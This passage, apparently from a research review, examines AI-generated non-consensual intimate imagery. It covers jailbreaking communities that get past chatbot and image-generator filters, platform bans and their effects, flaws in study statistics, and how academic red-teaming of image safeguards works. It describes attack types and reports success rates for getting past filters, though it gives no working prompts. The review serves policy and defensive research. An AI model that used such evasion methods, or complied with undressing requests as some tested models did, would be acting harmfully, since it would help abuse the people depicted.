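Text was different. Of the 17 people who wrote stories or role-played with a chatbot, 14 used ready-made services and only five had built their own systems. Many used a commercial chatbot they had jailbroken, and even participants without a technical background thought they could do this. Some preferred a jailbroken commercial model to an open one they could have run without restrictions. This contrast may explain part of the pattern on the 4chan board. People bother to jailbreak a hosted service when it is much better than the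 alternatives, and for sexual images, open-weight models with adapters already give many users what they want.

Such preferences can change quickly. Nine participants had tried to make videos and generally found the process costly and the results poor. Less than a year later, one of them wrote to the researchers that this was no longer true. By early 2026, about a third of the fakes on the 4chan board were videos.

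Mink and colleagues found that the people who discover jailbreaks are often not the people who use them to make sexual content. One software developer worked on whichever AI model other users were having the most trouble with and gave the results away, enjoying the puzzle and the reputation that came with solving it. A participant who belonged to both groups said the communities overlap but are mostly distinct. Other participants had seen people selling jailbreaking guides.

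The person who uses a jailbreak may therefore not know how it works. A moderator divided the members of one large community into experienced users, people who had tried ChatGPT and needed help with other models, and complete beginners who had come to learn. For the last two groups, whether somebody has already broken a safeguard and published the method matters more than how hard the safeguard is to break.

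Some jailbreak finders also work for the companies whose systems they attack. One participant tested models for a security company and said the vulnerable developers received the findings. Another said an acquaintance did similar work on Anthropic's Claude but still occasionally gave the community a jailbreak to use for fun. If this second-hand account is accurate, a developer's paid testers can also supply the community with the methods they are hired to find.

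### Motives

Sexual interest was a common reason for making the content, especially among people whose tastes commercial pornography did not serve. Participants also mentioned artistic expression, money, friendship and learning technical skills. Eleven had written code before and eight worked in the technology industry. Several described becoming absorbed in a technical problem, such as drawing realistic hands, and caring less about the sexual content.

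The filters themselves motivated some users. One writer who used ChatGPT for stories and poems became "very annoyed at the sanitization" and looked for communities that could get round it. Others met a refusal and became curious about what lay behind it. A moderator who wrote jailbreaking guides saw them as resistance to corporate censorship and enjoyed helping people break the companies' terms of service. People like this find a stricter filter a more interesting challenge.

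Three of the 28 participants disclosed that they had made NCII. The first had used a nudification app and trained an adapter on a celebrity because nobody else had published one. This participant said they were bored with pornography and wanted to try new things, but later denied having made any NCII. The second had used face-swapping software and trained an adapter on a stranger's face for a paying client, without asking afterwards what the client did with it. The third, the professional tester, had jailbroken a hosted generator to make sexual pictures of public figures, and said the pictures were meant to expose weak safeguards. But the tester's posts contained little or no explanation, and the researchers reported the material they found to the site that hosted it.

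Only one of the three is known to have used a jailbreak, but three people are far too few to estimate how common this is. Nor can three in 28 be treated as a rate of abuse, because the researchers recruited in places that forbid NCII and people have strong reasons to hide it. Participants were also English-speaking volunteers who tended to be unusually dedicated, so they resemble providers and jailbreak finders more than the casual requesters on 4chan. The interviews are useful mainly for showing which motives exist.

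None of the three said they wanted to hurt the person depicted, but none showed much awareness of the harm. Two other participants had refused paid requests for NCII, one of which was for sexual pictures of a member of the client's family.

### Filters that block lawful work

The participants' complaints about filters could be self-serving, since people who want forbidden content have a reason to call a filter excessive. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because the researchers recruited artists rather than makers of sexual content. They gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to GPT-4 and the image generator DALL·E 3 for five weeks in 2024, recorded their prompts and discussed the results with them in weekly workshops.

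DALL·E 3 rejected 401 of 2,092 prompts, or 19%. It repeatedly rejected one artist's attempts to make a picture in the style of Gustave Moreau, a symbolist painter whose mythological figures are often partly nude. A crochet artist who wanted reference pictures found that it rejected scenes with women more often than scenes with men. Another participant struggled to make pictures critical of the police. In the researchers' statistical model, "female" was among the 40 words most strongly associated with rejection, and "male" was among the 40 most strongly associated with acceptance.

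The 19% does not measure how often the filter wrongly blocked legitimate prompts, because the researchers did not judge whether each rejection was correct. Most participants were also more interested in testing or breaking the system than in using it for their work, and one person entered about a third of all the prompts. Participants tried many prompts more than once, so the 401 rejections represent fewer than 401 different ideas, and the filter sometimes accepted wording it had previously refused. The word analysis shows only association, because a word may appear in rejected prompts alongside others that caused the refusal.

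Even with these limits, the study shows that filters get in the way of lawful work, and that people with lawful aims learn to get round them. Taylor and colleagues describe artists developing workarounds that OpenAI's terms prohibited. Some of the skills an abuser needs are therefore also common among people who intend no harm, and a service that looks only for attempts at evasion will catch both groups.

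A more accurate classifier could correct over-blocking that comes from a filter's mistakes, such as rejecting a clothed woman where it would accept a clothed man. But if a filter rejects erotic art because the company forbids all nudity, it is working as intended, and only a change of policy would help. Taylor and colleagues favour letting users choose reduced moderation, combined with separate action against harms such as NCII. Mink and colleagues add that broad bans on sexual content may drive lawful creators into communities where abuse is normal, which is plausible, although their interviews did not test it.

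A more permissive policy would probably give people who want fictional or artistic material less reason to look for jailbreaks, but it would do little about requests for images of real people. The three makers of NCII gave reasons that included boredom, curiosity and money, but not irritation at filters, and the requesters on 4chan wanted pictures of particular women that no policy against NCII could allow. Loosening the rules on adult content is also risky if the service accepts photographs, as Grok showed.

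Mink and colleagues' interviewees included a developer of a commercial tool for making sexual images. The feature customers requested most would undress a person in an uploaded photograph. The developer refused to build it and did not let users upload photographs at all.

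## What bans and removals change

A developer who refuses to build a feature limits one tool, but the operators of a model-sharing hub or a forum can withdraw thousands of models at once or close the place where users request pictures. These removals are also safeguards when they are meant to stop people from making forbidden pictures, and researchers can judge them by comparing activity before and after.

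### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Card payment processors pushed Civitai to go further than its old rule against sexual images of real people. 404 Media reported that in spring 2025 the site banned some kinds of sexual content and stopped creators from earning money on likenesses of real people. This did not satisfy its payment processor. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, Civitai announced that it would pause card payments on 23 May, which left users unable to buy the site's virtual currency or start new memberships.

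Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the removal of every model and image depicting a real person. The ban covered both private individuals and celebrities, and applied to harmless pictures as well as sexual ones. It included fan art of film characters if the actor's face was shown. Civitai said it had to make the change to continue talks with specialist payment companies, and also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. It said such models might return if it and its partners could develop a way to verify consent.

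Under a rule this broad, moderators don't have to guess what someone will do with a model of a face, but they still have to recognise that the face belongs to a real person. 404 Media points out that this is hard for automated systems when the person is not famous. Hawkins and colleagues noted that the ban would remove all of the roughly 35,000 models they had analysed. Using data from Wagner and Cetinic, 404 Media later put the number deleted at 50,000 or more.

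The ban caused difficulty at first. In a Telegram channel for non-consensual pornography, users urged one another to save what they could and complained that many models were already gone. One prolific creator there reported being affected by the removal. A member of a project to archive the models said that many thousands could not be backed up. These are individual remarks, but they come from people who wanted the models and would have noticed the loss.

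Many users moved their models to another hub, Tensor.Art. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025, again because of payment processors. Payment processors can influence several hubs at once, but they have little power over volunteers who give files away.

A developer's licence has a similar limit. From 31 July 2025, Stability AI banned people from using its models to generate sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site was withdrawing the company's core models from its online generator, but copies on people's computers kept working.

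### Copies on Hugging Face

The archiving project grew to hundreds of members. In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face under names that did not indicate whom they depicted. People could find them through a separate index, but not by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. The models therefore remained available to people who knew about the project but became much harder for others to find.

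If Civitai deleted about 50,000 models, these copies make up roughly a tenth. The share that survived is probably higher, because the search may have missed some copies and others may exist elsewhere.

Cui and colleagues report that, of the models 4chan users shared from one archive in early 2026, 63.0% had been deleted from their original host at least once. This shows that deletion often fails to make a model unavailable. But the figure can't show what proportion of deleted models survive, because a deleted model could not appear in the archive unless someone had kept a copy.

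Hugging Face did little at first. Its policy banned sexual content "created without explicit consent", but 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models Transformer had sent it, left others online, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Removing files after a complaint has little lasting effect if the same accounts can keep uploading.

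By 2026, the concern had widened from downloadable files to working tools. Hugging Face hosts web applications, called Spaces, that let people run a model in a browser without downloading it. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and used a language model to check the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% had an output filter, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Checking the code could miss a safeguard inside the model, but when the researchers gave nine leading image-editing models a plain request to undress an AI-generated woman, seven complied.

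The researchers also put their own image-editing Spaces online for a week to record what people asked for. The Spaces returned only an error message. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73% as a minimum because they had not advertised the Spaces for adult content. That is uncertain because a few people may have rephrased failed requests many times, which the researchers could not check without recording anything that could identify users.

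Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person, so a ban on celebrity adapters would do little about most of them.

In a July letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain its safeguards. She cited press reports that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards but had said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. A week later, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII. Hugging Face could test each Space this way before letting the public use it, which would be a practical alternative to platform-wide filtering. The prototype does not disprove the company's claim, because it tests tools rather than each user's request.

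The two hubs' written rules still differ. Civitai's 2025 policy bans all likenesses of real people, and Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* described Civitai's ban on deepfake pornography as still in place in February 2026. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without consent and any sexual content involving minors, so its moderators must judge a model's purpose. Enforcement remains uneven. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) found in November that Hugging Face had removed one language model marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones online.

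### The closure of MrDeepFakes

Closing a whole site should be harder to undo than deleting individual files. MrDeepFakes, which published sexual fakes of celebrities and let users commission them, launched in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. It shut down on 4 or 5 May 2025, saying a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing nonconsensual intimate imagery, on 28 April, but nobody has confirmed that the bill caused the closure.

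Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. These were 4chan's request board and two large pornography sites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid publicising them. They treated the House vote and the closure as one event because the two were too close together to separate. They counted weekly posts on all three sites. They also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months, on Websites A and B but not on 4chan, where posters are anonymous.

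A simple before-and-after comparison would confuse the effect of the event with growth that was already under way. The researchers therefore estimated what would have happened otherwise from sections of the same site devoted to other kinds of pornography:

expected activity in week t = w₁ × activity in section 1 + … + wₙ × activity in section n

The researchers used a method called synthetic control. They chose the weights w, which are zero or positive and add up to 1, so that the weighted average matched the section for fakes as closely as possible before the event. The estimated effect is the gap between actual and expected activity after the event.

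Gaps can also arise by chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if the event had affected that one instead. They then ranked all the sections by this ratio:

mean squared gap after the event ÷ mean squared gap before it

If the section for fakes ranks first among 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
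|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes | New contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
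| 4chan, request board | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The increases equalled about a third of average weekly posts on 4chan, about half on Website A and about a ninth on Website B. Website B's drop in celebrity posts could be due to chance or to users changing how they labelled their pictures.

The 4chan result is the least certain. With only ten boards to rank, the p-value could not have been lower than 0.100. An incident also took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the House vote, so some of the later activity may have been users returning after the outage. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro classified 86.1% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts as requests for sexual fakes, but most posts are replies. Cui and colleagues later found that about one post in five was a request. At that rate, the extra 3,294 posts a week would include about 690 requests.

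On Website A, activity began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, weeks before the vote. Users may have anticipated the new law, but a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act also fell on 16 March. When the researchers moved the start of the event to that date, the gap hardly changed, at 762.7 posts a week. The size of the increase therefore depends little on the exact start date, but its cause remains unclear.

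Image generators were also improving quickly in 2025. Better tools would increase the number of AI fakes without affecting other kinds of pornography, so a synthetic control built from those other kinds can't correct for this trend. The study is therefore good evidence that the vote and the closure did not cause a large, lasting fall on these three sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the rise.

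MrDeepFakes was also probably too small for its former users to account for most of the increase. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on the site over seven years, or about 130 a week, which is less than a fifth of the weekly increase on Website A alone. The site may have been busier near the end, and the two counts may define posts differently, but the difference suggests that much of the increase was new activity rather than displacement.

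### What the law requires of hosts and tools

The study ended in September 2025, before the Take It Down Act's requirements for platforms took effect on 19 May 2026. Under these requirements, platforms that host users' content must remove NCII, including AI-made images, within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms and found that all but one had some way to report such images by the deadline, though having a form does not show how quickly a platform acts. Fanvue's *New Policy* (2026) also promises reasonable steps to stop people from uploading a removed picture again.

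The effect of a duty to remove images depends heavily on the host. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no formal way to request removal on Website A, while Website B generally seemed to comply with requests. On 4chan, posts disappear within days, often before anyone can process a complaint. The duty covers images but not the tools that make them, so it does not require a hub to remove an adapter that could produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

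Minnesota has a law against nudification tools themselves, which Elon Musk's side challenged in court. Masnick and Moody, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, report that a judge ruled against the challenge in September 2026. The judge relied on the challengers having waited almost three months to sue, which does not settle whether the law is constitutional. Masnick argues that the law is too broad, partly because it also covers images made with consent.

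Britain's Online Safety Act, the law behind Ofcom's case against X, also requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, including NCII. Ofcom has fined 4chan under the Act, and 4chan disputes the enforcement. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reported in July 2026 that Britain, like the EU, had taken steps to ban nudification apps.

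Bouchaud and Semenzin write that the EU's rule prohibits AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images, and also those that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. It therefore covers more than apps sold for undressing people. The European Parliament approved the rule on 16 June 2026 as an amendment to the AI Act, subject to formal adoption by the member states' governments. It was due to apply from 2 December, so there has been no time to see its effects.

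*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes the concern that a ban on apps will miss tools on model hubs. The ban's wording about safeguards could cover many Spaces, but regulators would still have to decide whether the Space's creator, the model's developer or Hugging Face is responsible. France's high commissioner for children has already referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

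### Displacement or a higher cost

Past cases support the argument that removals only move abuse elsewhere. MrDeepFakes grew out of a ban, and guides to image-making spread on another 4chan board after the request board closed in May 2026. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also point to two 2018 US laws against online sex trafficking. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed, but within months advertisements and visitors had increased on sites outside US jurisdiction.

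The opposing argument is that a community loses some people each time it moves. Some of Civitai's deleted models may be gone for good, and the surviving copies are hard to find without knowing where to look. A committed creator will search for them, but a teenager who would have downloaded a model from the first page of search results may not.

These arguments are compatible because they concern different users. Researchers have much better evidence about committed users, who post on forums, than about people who give up after a failed search and leave no record. Civitai's ban probably reduced casual use of celebrity adapters, but nobody has measured the reduction. The ban's benefit will shrink as more people use image editors that need no adapter.

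Researchers could measure the ban's effect by matching the copies on Hugging Face to the original files and comparing total weekly downloads before and after the ban. If removal only displaces users, downloads should recover once copies become available. If it deters casual users, downloads should stay well below the old level, even for models that remain available.

Because the archive is incomplete, models of some people survived and models of others apparently did not. Researchers could check whether new fakes became rarer for the second group. They would have to compare people of similar popularity, because archivists probably saved the most popular models first.

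When a forum closes, it is important to distinguish people who move to another site from those who start posting fakes for the first time. Website A gained about 111 newly active contributors a week beyond the estimate, but these could be former MrDeepFakes users, existing members returning after a break, or people who had never posted fakes before. Matching usernames and writing styles across sites could separate some of them, although it would raise privacy concerns and miss anyone who changed both. Researchers could also ask representative samples of teenagers and adults, before and after a ban, whether they had tried to make such a picture and succeeded.

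## What community data can and cannot show

Representative surveys are slow and expensive, so most of what researchers know about misuse comes from public posts. A post is good evidence that someone made, shared or asked for a picture. But using posts to estimate how often a safeguard fails, or how most people use image generators, requires assumptions about what people didn't post.

### Failed attempts and private use

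Someone who gets a forbidden picture may post it, but someone whose request a filter blocked has nothing to show. Suppose that a share p of attempts succeed, and that users post a share s of their successes and a share f of their failures. Anyone reading the forum then sees this success rate:

visible success rate = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Forum posts can show that a filter failed and what kind of picture got through, but measuring how often it fails requires a record of every attempt. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, and users post half of their successes but only one in a thousand of their failures, about 83% of the attempts on the forum will be successes. Counting the successes doesn't give the failure rate either, because 10,000 attempts against this filter produce as many pictures as 1,000 attempts against one that stops only 90%.

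Grok's public threads come closer to such a record, but Fontana and colleagues selected conversations in which Grok had made an image, so their estimate of about 3% leaves out the requests Grok refused. The unanswered requests on 4chan's board are weak evidence about filters, because many providers there had no filter to get past.

A site's rules also affect how users describe what they share. Hawkins and colleagues labelled a model as sexual only if its title indicated that purpose, so a stricter site rule could lower the count simply because creators chose vaguer titles.

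Forum studies miss people who make pictures only for themselves. Figures for commercial "nudify" apps suggest that there are many such people. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that 38 of these apps on Apple's and Google's stores had a combined 483 million downloads, and that researchers later uncovered a network of more than 400 apps and websites. Downloads are a poor measure of abuse, especially as apps in that network are disguised as harmless tools, and their deepfake functions appear only after installation. But if just one in a thousand of the 483 million downloads had led to a single fake, there would be 483,000 fakes, about 20 times the number that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan in 41 days.

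Revenue is another rough indication of scale. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that this business is worth up to $36 million a year. Converting that sum into a number of images would require knowing what customers paid, and Cui and colleagues cite a price as low as $0.06 per image.

Cui and colleagues studied the 4chan board because its users openly request sexual fakes, so the large number of requests there can't show how common such requests are among all image generator users. Estimating that would take a sample of users chosen without regard to what they make. The board is more useful for learning how requesters find providers, which tools they use and whom they target.

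### Why studies disagree about celebrities

Studies of model-sharing hubs and marketplaces found that most targets were celebrities. On 4chan, Cui and colleagues found that 55.78% of the fakes showed people who were not celebrities. They compare this with 4.7% in earlier research and describe a shift from public figures to people in users' own social circles.

Much of the difference comes from where researchers looked. MrDeepFakes, a marketplace studied in some of the earlier research, allowed only celebrities as targets. Hubs show what suppliers choose to publish, which favours famous people, while the 4chan board shows what users ask for. Hawkins and colleagues also built their largest collection from models tagged "Celebrity", so famous people were likely to dominate it.

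Fakes of private people are also harder to notice than fakes of celebrities. Cui and colleagues found that the ten most targeted celebrities accounted for 15.71% of all celebrity material, and one celebrity appeared in 38 threads. A researcher or journalist who looks at only part of the internet will probably come across fakes of these celebrities. A private person may never learn of a fake that stays in one thread, or may know and stay silent to protect their privacy.

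But the board's request format doesn't fully explain this. Civitai's bounties were requests too, and Ghosh and colleagues found that those for real people mostly named actors and other public figures. Bounties cost money, came from a registered account and usually asked for an adapter, which takes a set of photographs to train. On 4chan, an anonymous user could post one photograph and pay nothing. The bounty data also end in January 2025, before the release of several image editors that can work from a single picture.

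Even the 4chan requests are an imperfect measure of what people want. Some providers refused to make fakes of celebrities, which would discourage users from asking for them. People can also often find existing fakes of a famous actor, but they have to request or make fakes of a classmate. Both factors would raise the share of requests for fakes of private people.

The 4chan study therefore gives good evidence that research on hubs missed many private targets, but weaker evidence that targets changed over time. To measure change, researchers would need to study the same board with the same methods in different years.

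### How classifier errors affect the result

The 55.78% figure also depends on how well software recognises celebrities. Cui and colleagues sorted the fakes with Google's Gemini model, which classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. They do not say how many of those images showed celebrities, or how many of the 12 errors were failures to recognise one.

Let q be the share of fakes that the classifier labels as non-celebrities, and p the true share. If it misses a share a of the celebrities and mistakes a share b of the other people for celebrities, then:

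q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

The table shows this formula's results under different assumptions about the 12 errors. The calculations are illustrative and use an assumed test set of 50 celebrities and 50 other people.

| Assumption about the errors | a | b | Non-celebrity share of fakes | Non-celebrity share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0 | 55.8% | 74.8% |
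| Equally common in both groups | 0.12 | 0.12 | 57.6% | 82.6% |
| All missed celebrities | 0.24 | 0 | 41.8% | 66.8% |
| All false celebrities | 0 | 0.24 | 73.4% | 98.4% |

If the errors are symmetric, the corrected share is (0.5578 − 0.12) / 0.76, or 57.6%, so the conclusion still holds. If every error was a missed celebrity, the share is (0.5578 − 0.24) / 0.76, or 41.8%, which is no longer a majority. If the test set had fewer than 50 celebrities, the same 12 misses would imply a higher miss rate and a lower share.

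The classifier probably missed celebrities more often than it mistook ordinary people for them. An early version made the second error too often, so the researchers added another check and told the model to name a celebrity only when very confident. Their instructions also treated good lighting and a clean background as signs of fame, so the model could mistake a celebrity's casual selfie for a photograph of an ordinary person. Gemini is also unlikely to recognise many of the less famous influencers whom the study counts as celebrities.

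If the classifier never mistook other people for celebrities, missing just under 12% of celebrities would bring the true share of non-celebrities down to half. That would be about six misses in a test set with 50 celebrities. The majority among requests is much more secure, because it would disappear only if the classifier missed almost half of the celebrities. But the correction is rougher for requests, because the software first looked for a name in the text and examined the photograph only if it found none.

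The test used only 100 images, which adds further uncertainty. With sampling error alone, the classifier's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 93%. Cui and colleagues could reduce the uncertainty by checking several hundred images and reporting each type of error separately.

Comparisons within the study are more reliable than its overall percentages. Non-celebrities appeared in 60.26% of the videos and 53.47% of the images. Classification errors at the same rates in both groups would narrow this gap rather than create it. The gap fits the researchers' explanation that video tools need only one photograph of the target, but it may also arise because faces are harder to recognise in videos.

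These percentages are shares of files, not people. The study found 2,700 celebrities in roughly 10,700 files, or about four files each, while other people usually appeared in only a few. Counting each person once would probably increase the share of private targets.

### Evidence from outside the communities

The provider of a hosted service could use its logs to calculate the failure rates missing from forum posts, because it receives every request, including those it refuses. Microsoft's investigators, for example, could describe how members of Storm-2139 altered blocked prompts and retried them. Outsiders learn less from enforcement reports, which cover only the abuse that a company detected. If a provider bans twice as many accounts as the year before, abuse may have doubled or detection may have improved.

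Outsiders have seen some records through security failures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes a security researcher's account of a South Korean image service's exposed database. The exposed database held 93,485 images and data files, some of which linked users' prompts to the resulting images. Such records reflect real use more closely than forum posts do, but they may still leave out refusals because they link prompts to finished images.

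A larger leak became public in December 2025. Fowler (2025), in *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images Including DeepFakes*, describes a database of 1,099,985 records from another image service. Nearly all the files in a limited sample were pornographic, and some appeared to be unaltered photographs of real people that users may have uploaded as source material. Fowler does not give the sample size. The service also allowed adult content, so its users probably differ from those of a general image generator.

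Another 2025 leak bears on the celebrity question. A Mashable report in the AI Incident Database describes nearly two million exposed images and videos from an erotic chatbot and image service. Many showed private citizens, and the files included Snapchat screenshots and at least one yearbook photo. 404 Media, which broke the story, concluded that people were making AI pornography of ordinary people at scale. This supports the 4chan finding with evidence that doesn't depend on the board's customs or on Gemini, although neither account gives the share of the material that showed private people.

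Interviews can reveal motives and failed attempts that people do not post about, as well as conduct that a questionnaire would miss. Three people told Mink and colleagues that they had made NCII, but none had mentioned it in the screening survey. It came up only when they described their work.

Victim surveys can include people whose images never appeared on a public forum. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. Researchers surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, then scaled up the results using population and internet-use figures. In some countries, the rate was one child in 25, or about 40 children in a sample of 1,000, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 2.8% to 5.2%. Children can report only the fakes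 they know about, and many would not know which tool someone had used.

Official complaints capture far less. UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026) found that fewer than 1% of cases were reported to authorities and more than 40% were never disclosed to anyone. In 57% of cases, the child already knew someone involved, which is consistent with the idea that people make fakes of those around them. This support is indirect, because the survey covers all kinds of sexual abuse involving digital technology. Most of the data from 12 of the 21 countries also date from 2020 and 2021, before today's image generators.

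### Research ethics

Researchers who name a site where people make sexual fakes may send it new users. Cui and colleagues named 4chan because earlier studies and news reports had already done so, and because they hoped to support more concrete policy proposals. They withheld the name of an archive that supplied 98.7% of the explicit models because they knew of no earlier research documenting it. Withholding a name makes it harder for others to check the findings or put pressure on the site, but researchers can still share the name privately with regulators and other researchers.

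Ghosh and colleagues faced a similar choice about Civitai. They acknowledged that their findings could inform people who want to misuse the site, but judged that alerting potential victims and policymakers was worth the risk.

Collecting the images creates legal and ethical problems. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, and a researcher who downloads a forum's pictures in bulk can't know beforehand what they contain. Fowler says he never downloads or takes screenshots of material that may be illegal. Cui and colleagues kept their files within the research team, released only their code, and offered anonymised data on request. Their ethics statement does not describe a procedure for images of minors. This is a serious omission because the study downloaded nearly 50,000 files from such a board.

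Using commercial AI to classify pictures can also spread them further. Cui and colleagues write that they shared no data with external parties, but they used services from Google and Hive AI, and using such services normally requires uploading the images. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They warn that the pictures they submitted to OpenAI may show people who never consented, and that OpenAI keeps such data for up to 30 days by default. They suggest that future studies consider models that run on the researchers' own computers.

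Protecting victims can also conflict with learning about abuse. Mink and colleagues warned participants that they would report anyone who described in detail making CSAM or publicly posting NCII of an identifiable person. The warning gave participants a reason to hide the conduct the researchers most needed to understand. The team also excluded students from the project, partly because participants might retaliate by making fakes of the researchers.

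A prompt that still works is both evidence of a weakness and a means of exploiting it. With a hosted service, researchers can report the problem and give the provider time to fix it. Mindgard, for example, reported its first finding to OpenAI about three weeks before publishing it. With an open-weight model, a published prompt could help abusers for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model. Researchers can instead publish the type of failure, the number of attempts and the success rate, and share the exact prompt only with the developer and trusted researchers. But other readers then can't test the claim.

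## How academic red-teaming compares with what users do

Forum posts leave out most failed attempts to get past image safeguards. Red-teaming researchers can record every attempt, so they can measure how often the safeguards fail. But their results apply only to the attacker and system they chose to test, and both often differ from what is common online.

### What laboratory tests assume

Most academic tests keep one model fixed, run a list of prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures, and have software judge the results. They also assume the attacker has a certain level of access to the model. An attacker with full access has the model's files and can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the model's internal numbers. An attacker with query-only access can only send prompts and look at the pictures that come back. An attacker with no access prepares prompts on a different model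 and hopes they also work on the target.

Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider, a defence that recognises unsafe prompts from the text encoder's output, against an attacker assumed to know the model's weights and every defence in use. No attack they tried succeeded more than 5.48% of the time, while success rates against commercial text filters ranged from 2.06% to 99.16%. A filter can therefore appear nearly perfect or almost useless depending on which attack a researcher chooses.

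Researchers have published attacks that reword a forbidden request in natural language, use software to search for odd strings of text that the model treats the same way, or interfere with the picture while the model is generating it. They also call some prompts attacks even though nobody wrote them for that purpose. For example, Qi and colleagues count I2P among the rewording attacks, although its prompts came from people on a server with no filter to evade.

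In *SafeText*, Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025) used a wider mixture of prompts to test a defence that retrains the text encoder. They took 1,000 prompts that users had posted on Civitai, 2,000 captions that software had written for sexual images, and 229 prompts from I2P. I2P has more than 4,700 prompts, but they had GPT-4o remove those that looked safe. They also generated 200 prompts with each of three published attacks, using public code and default settings. The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, because earlier defence papers had used it. This makes the methods easier to compare, but the results are less informative about newer generators.

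Hu and colleagues measured nudity with NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. On the 229 I2P prompts, the erasure method MACE removed 90.8% of the nudity NudeNet detected. Chen and colleagues had found that MACE removed only 33.1% of unsafe pictures from I2P. Hu and colleagues tested nudity alone, while Chen and colleagues asked each method to suppress nudity, violence and horror at once. The teams also used different subsets of the prompts and counted different things. A developer's idea of how well MACE works would therefore depend heavily on which paper they read.

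Automated attacks are not always harder to stop than prompts written by users. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) used four published methods to make attacked versions of 647 I2P prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, five of the six defences they compared let through slightly fewer unsafe pictures from the attacked versions than from the originals. Their own defence, which corrects the picture during generation, let through 17% from the attacked versions and 21% from the originals. Altering the prompts may have removed some of their original meaning.

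Han and Lee also tested an attacker who interferes partway through generation. Under their defence, the share of unsafe pictures rose from 19% to between 28% and 48%, depending on when the attacker interfered, compared with 51% to 69% under the other defences. The test shows that their method can respond to late changes. But someone with this much control could usually switch the defence off, so few people who want a forbidden picture would use this attack.

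### How the attempt limit changes the success rate

An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless you know how many attempts each attack got. If each try independently has a 2% chance of producing a forbidden picture, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

For the same safeguard, a paper would report a success rate of 2% if it counted each attempt separately, but 64% if it gave each target request 50 tries and counted the request as a success when any of them worked.

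| Tries per request | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

These figures assume that every request is equally difficult. If 2 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 98 never do, the rate per attempt is still 2%, but extra attempts do not raise the share of requests that succeed. Real systems probably fall somewhere between these cases. To show where, researchers would have to report results for each request as well as the overall average.

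Han and Lee report both average and worst-case results. With no defence, 41% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the original I2P prompts were unsafe. Their defence cut this to 21%. They also estimated the highest proportion of unsafe pictures a user would expect to meet within a batch of 25 prompts, which fell only from 95% to 68%. Someone who tries many prompts and keeps the most productive one will therefore notice much less improvement than the average suggests.

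### Volunteers as attackers

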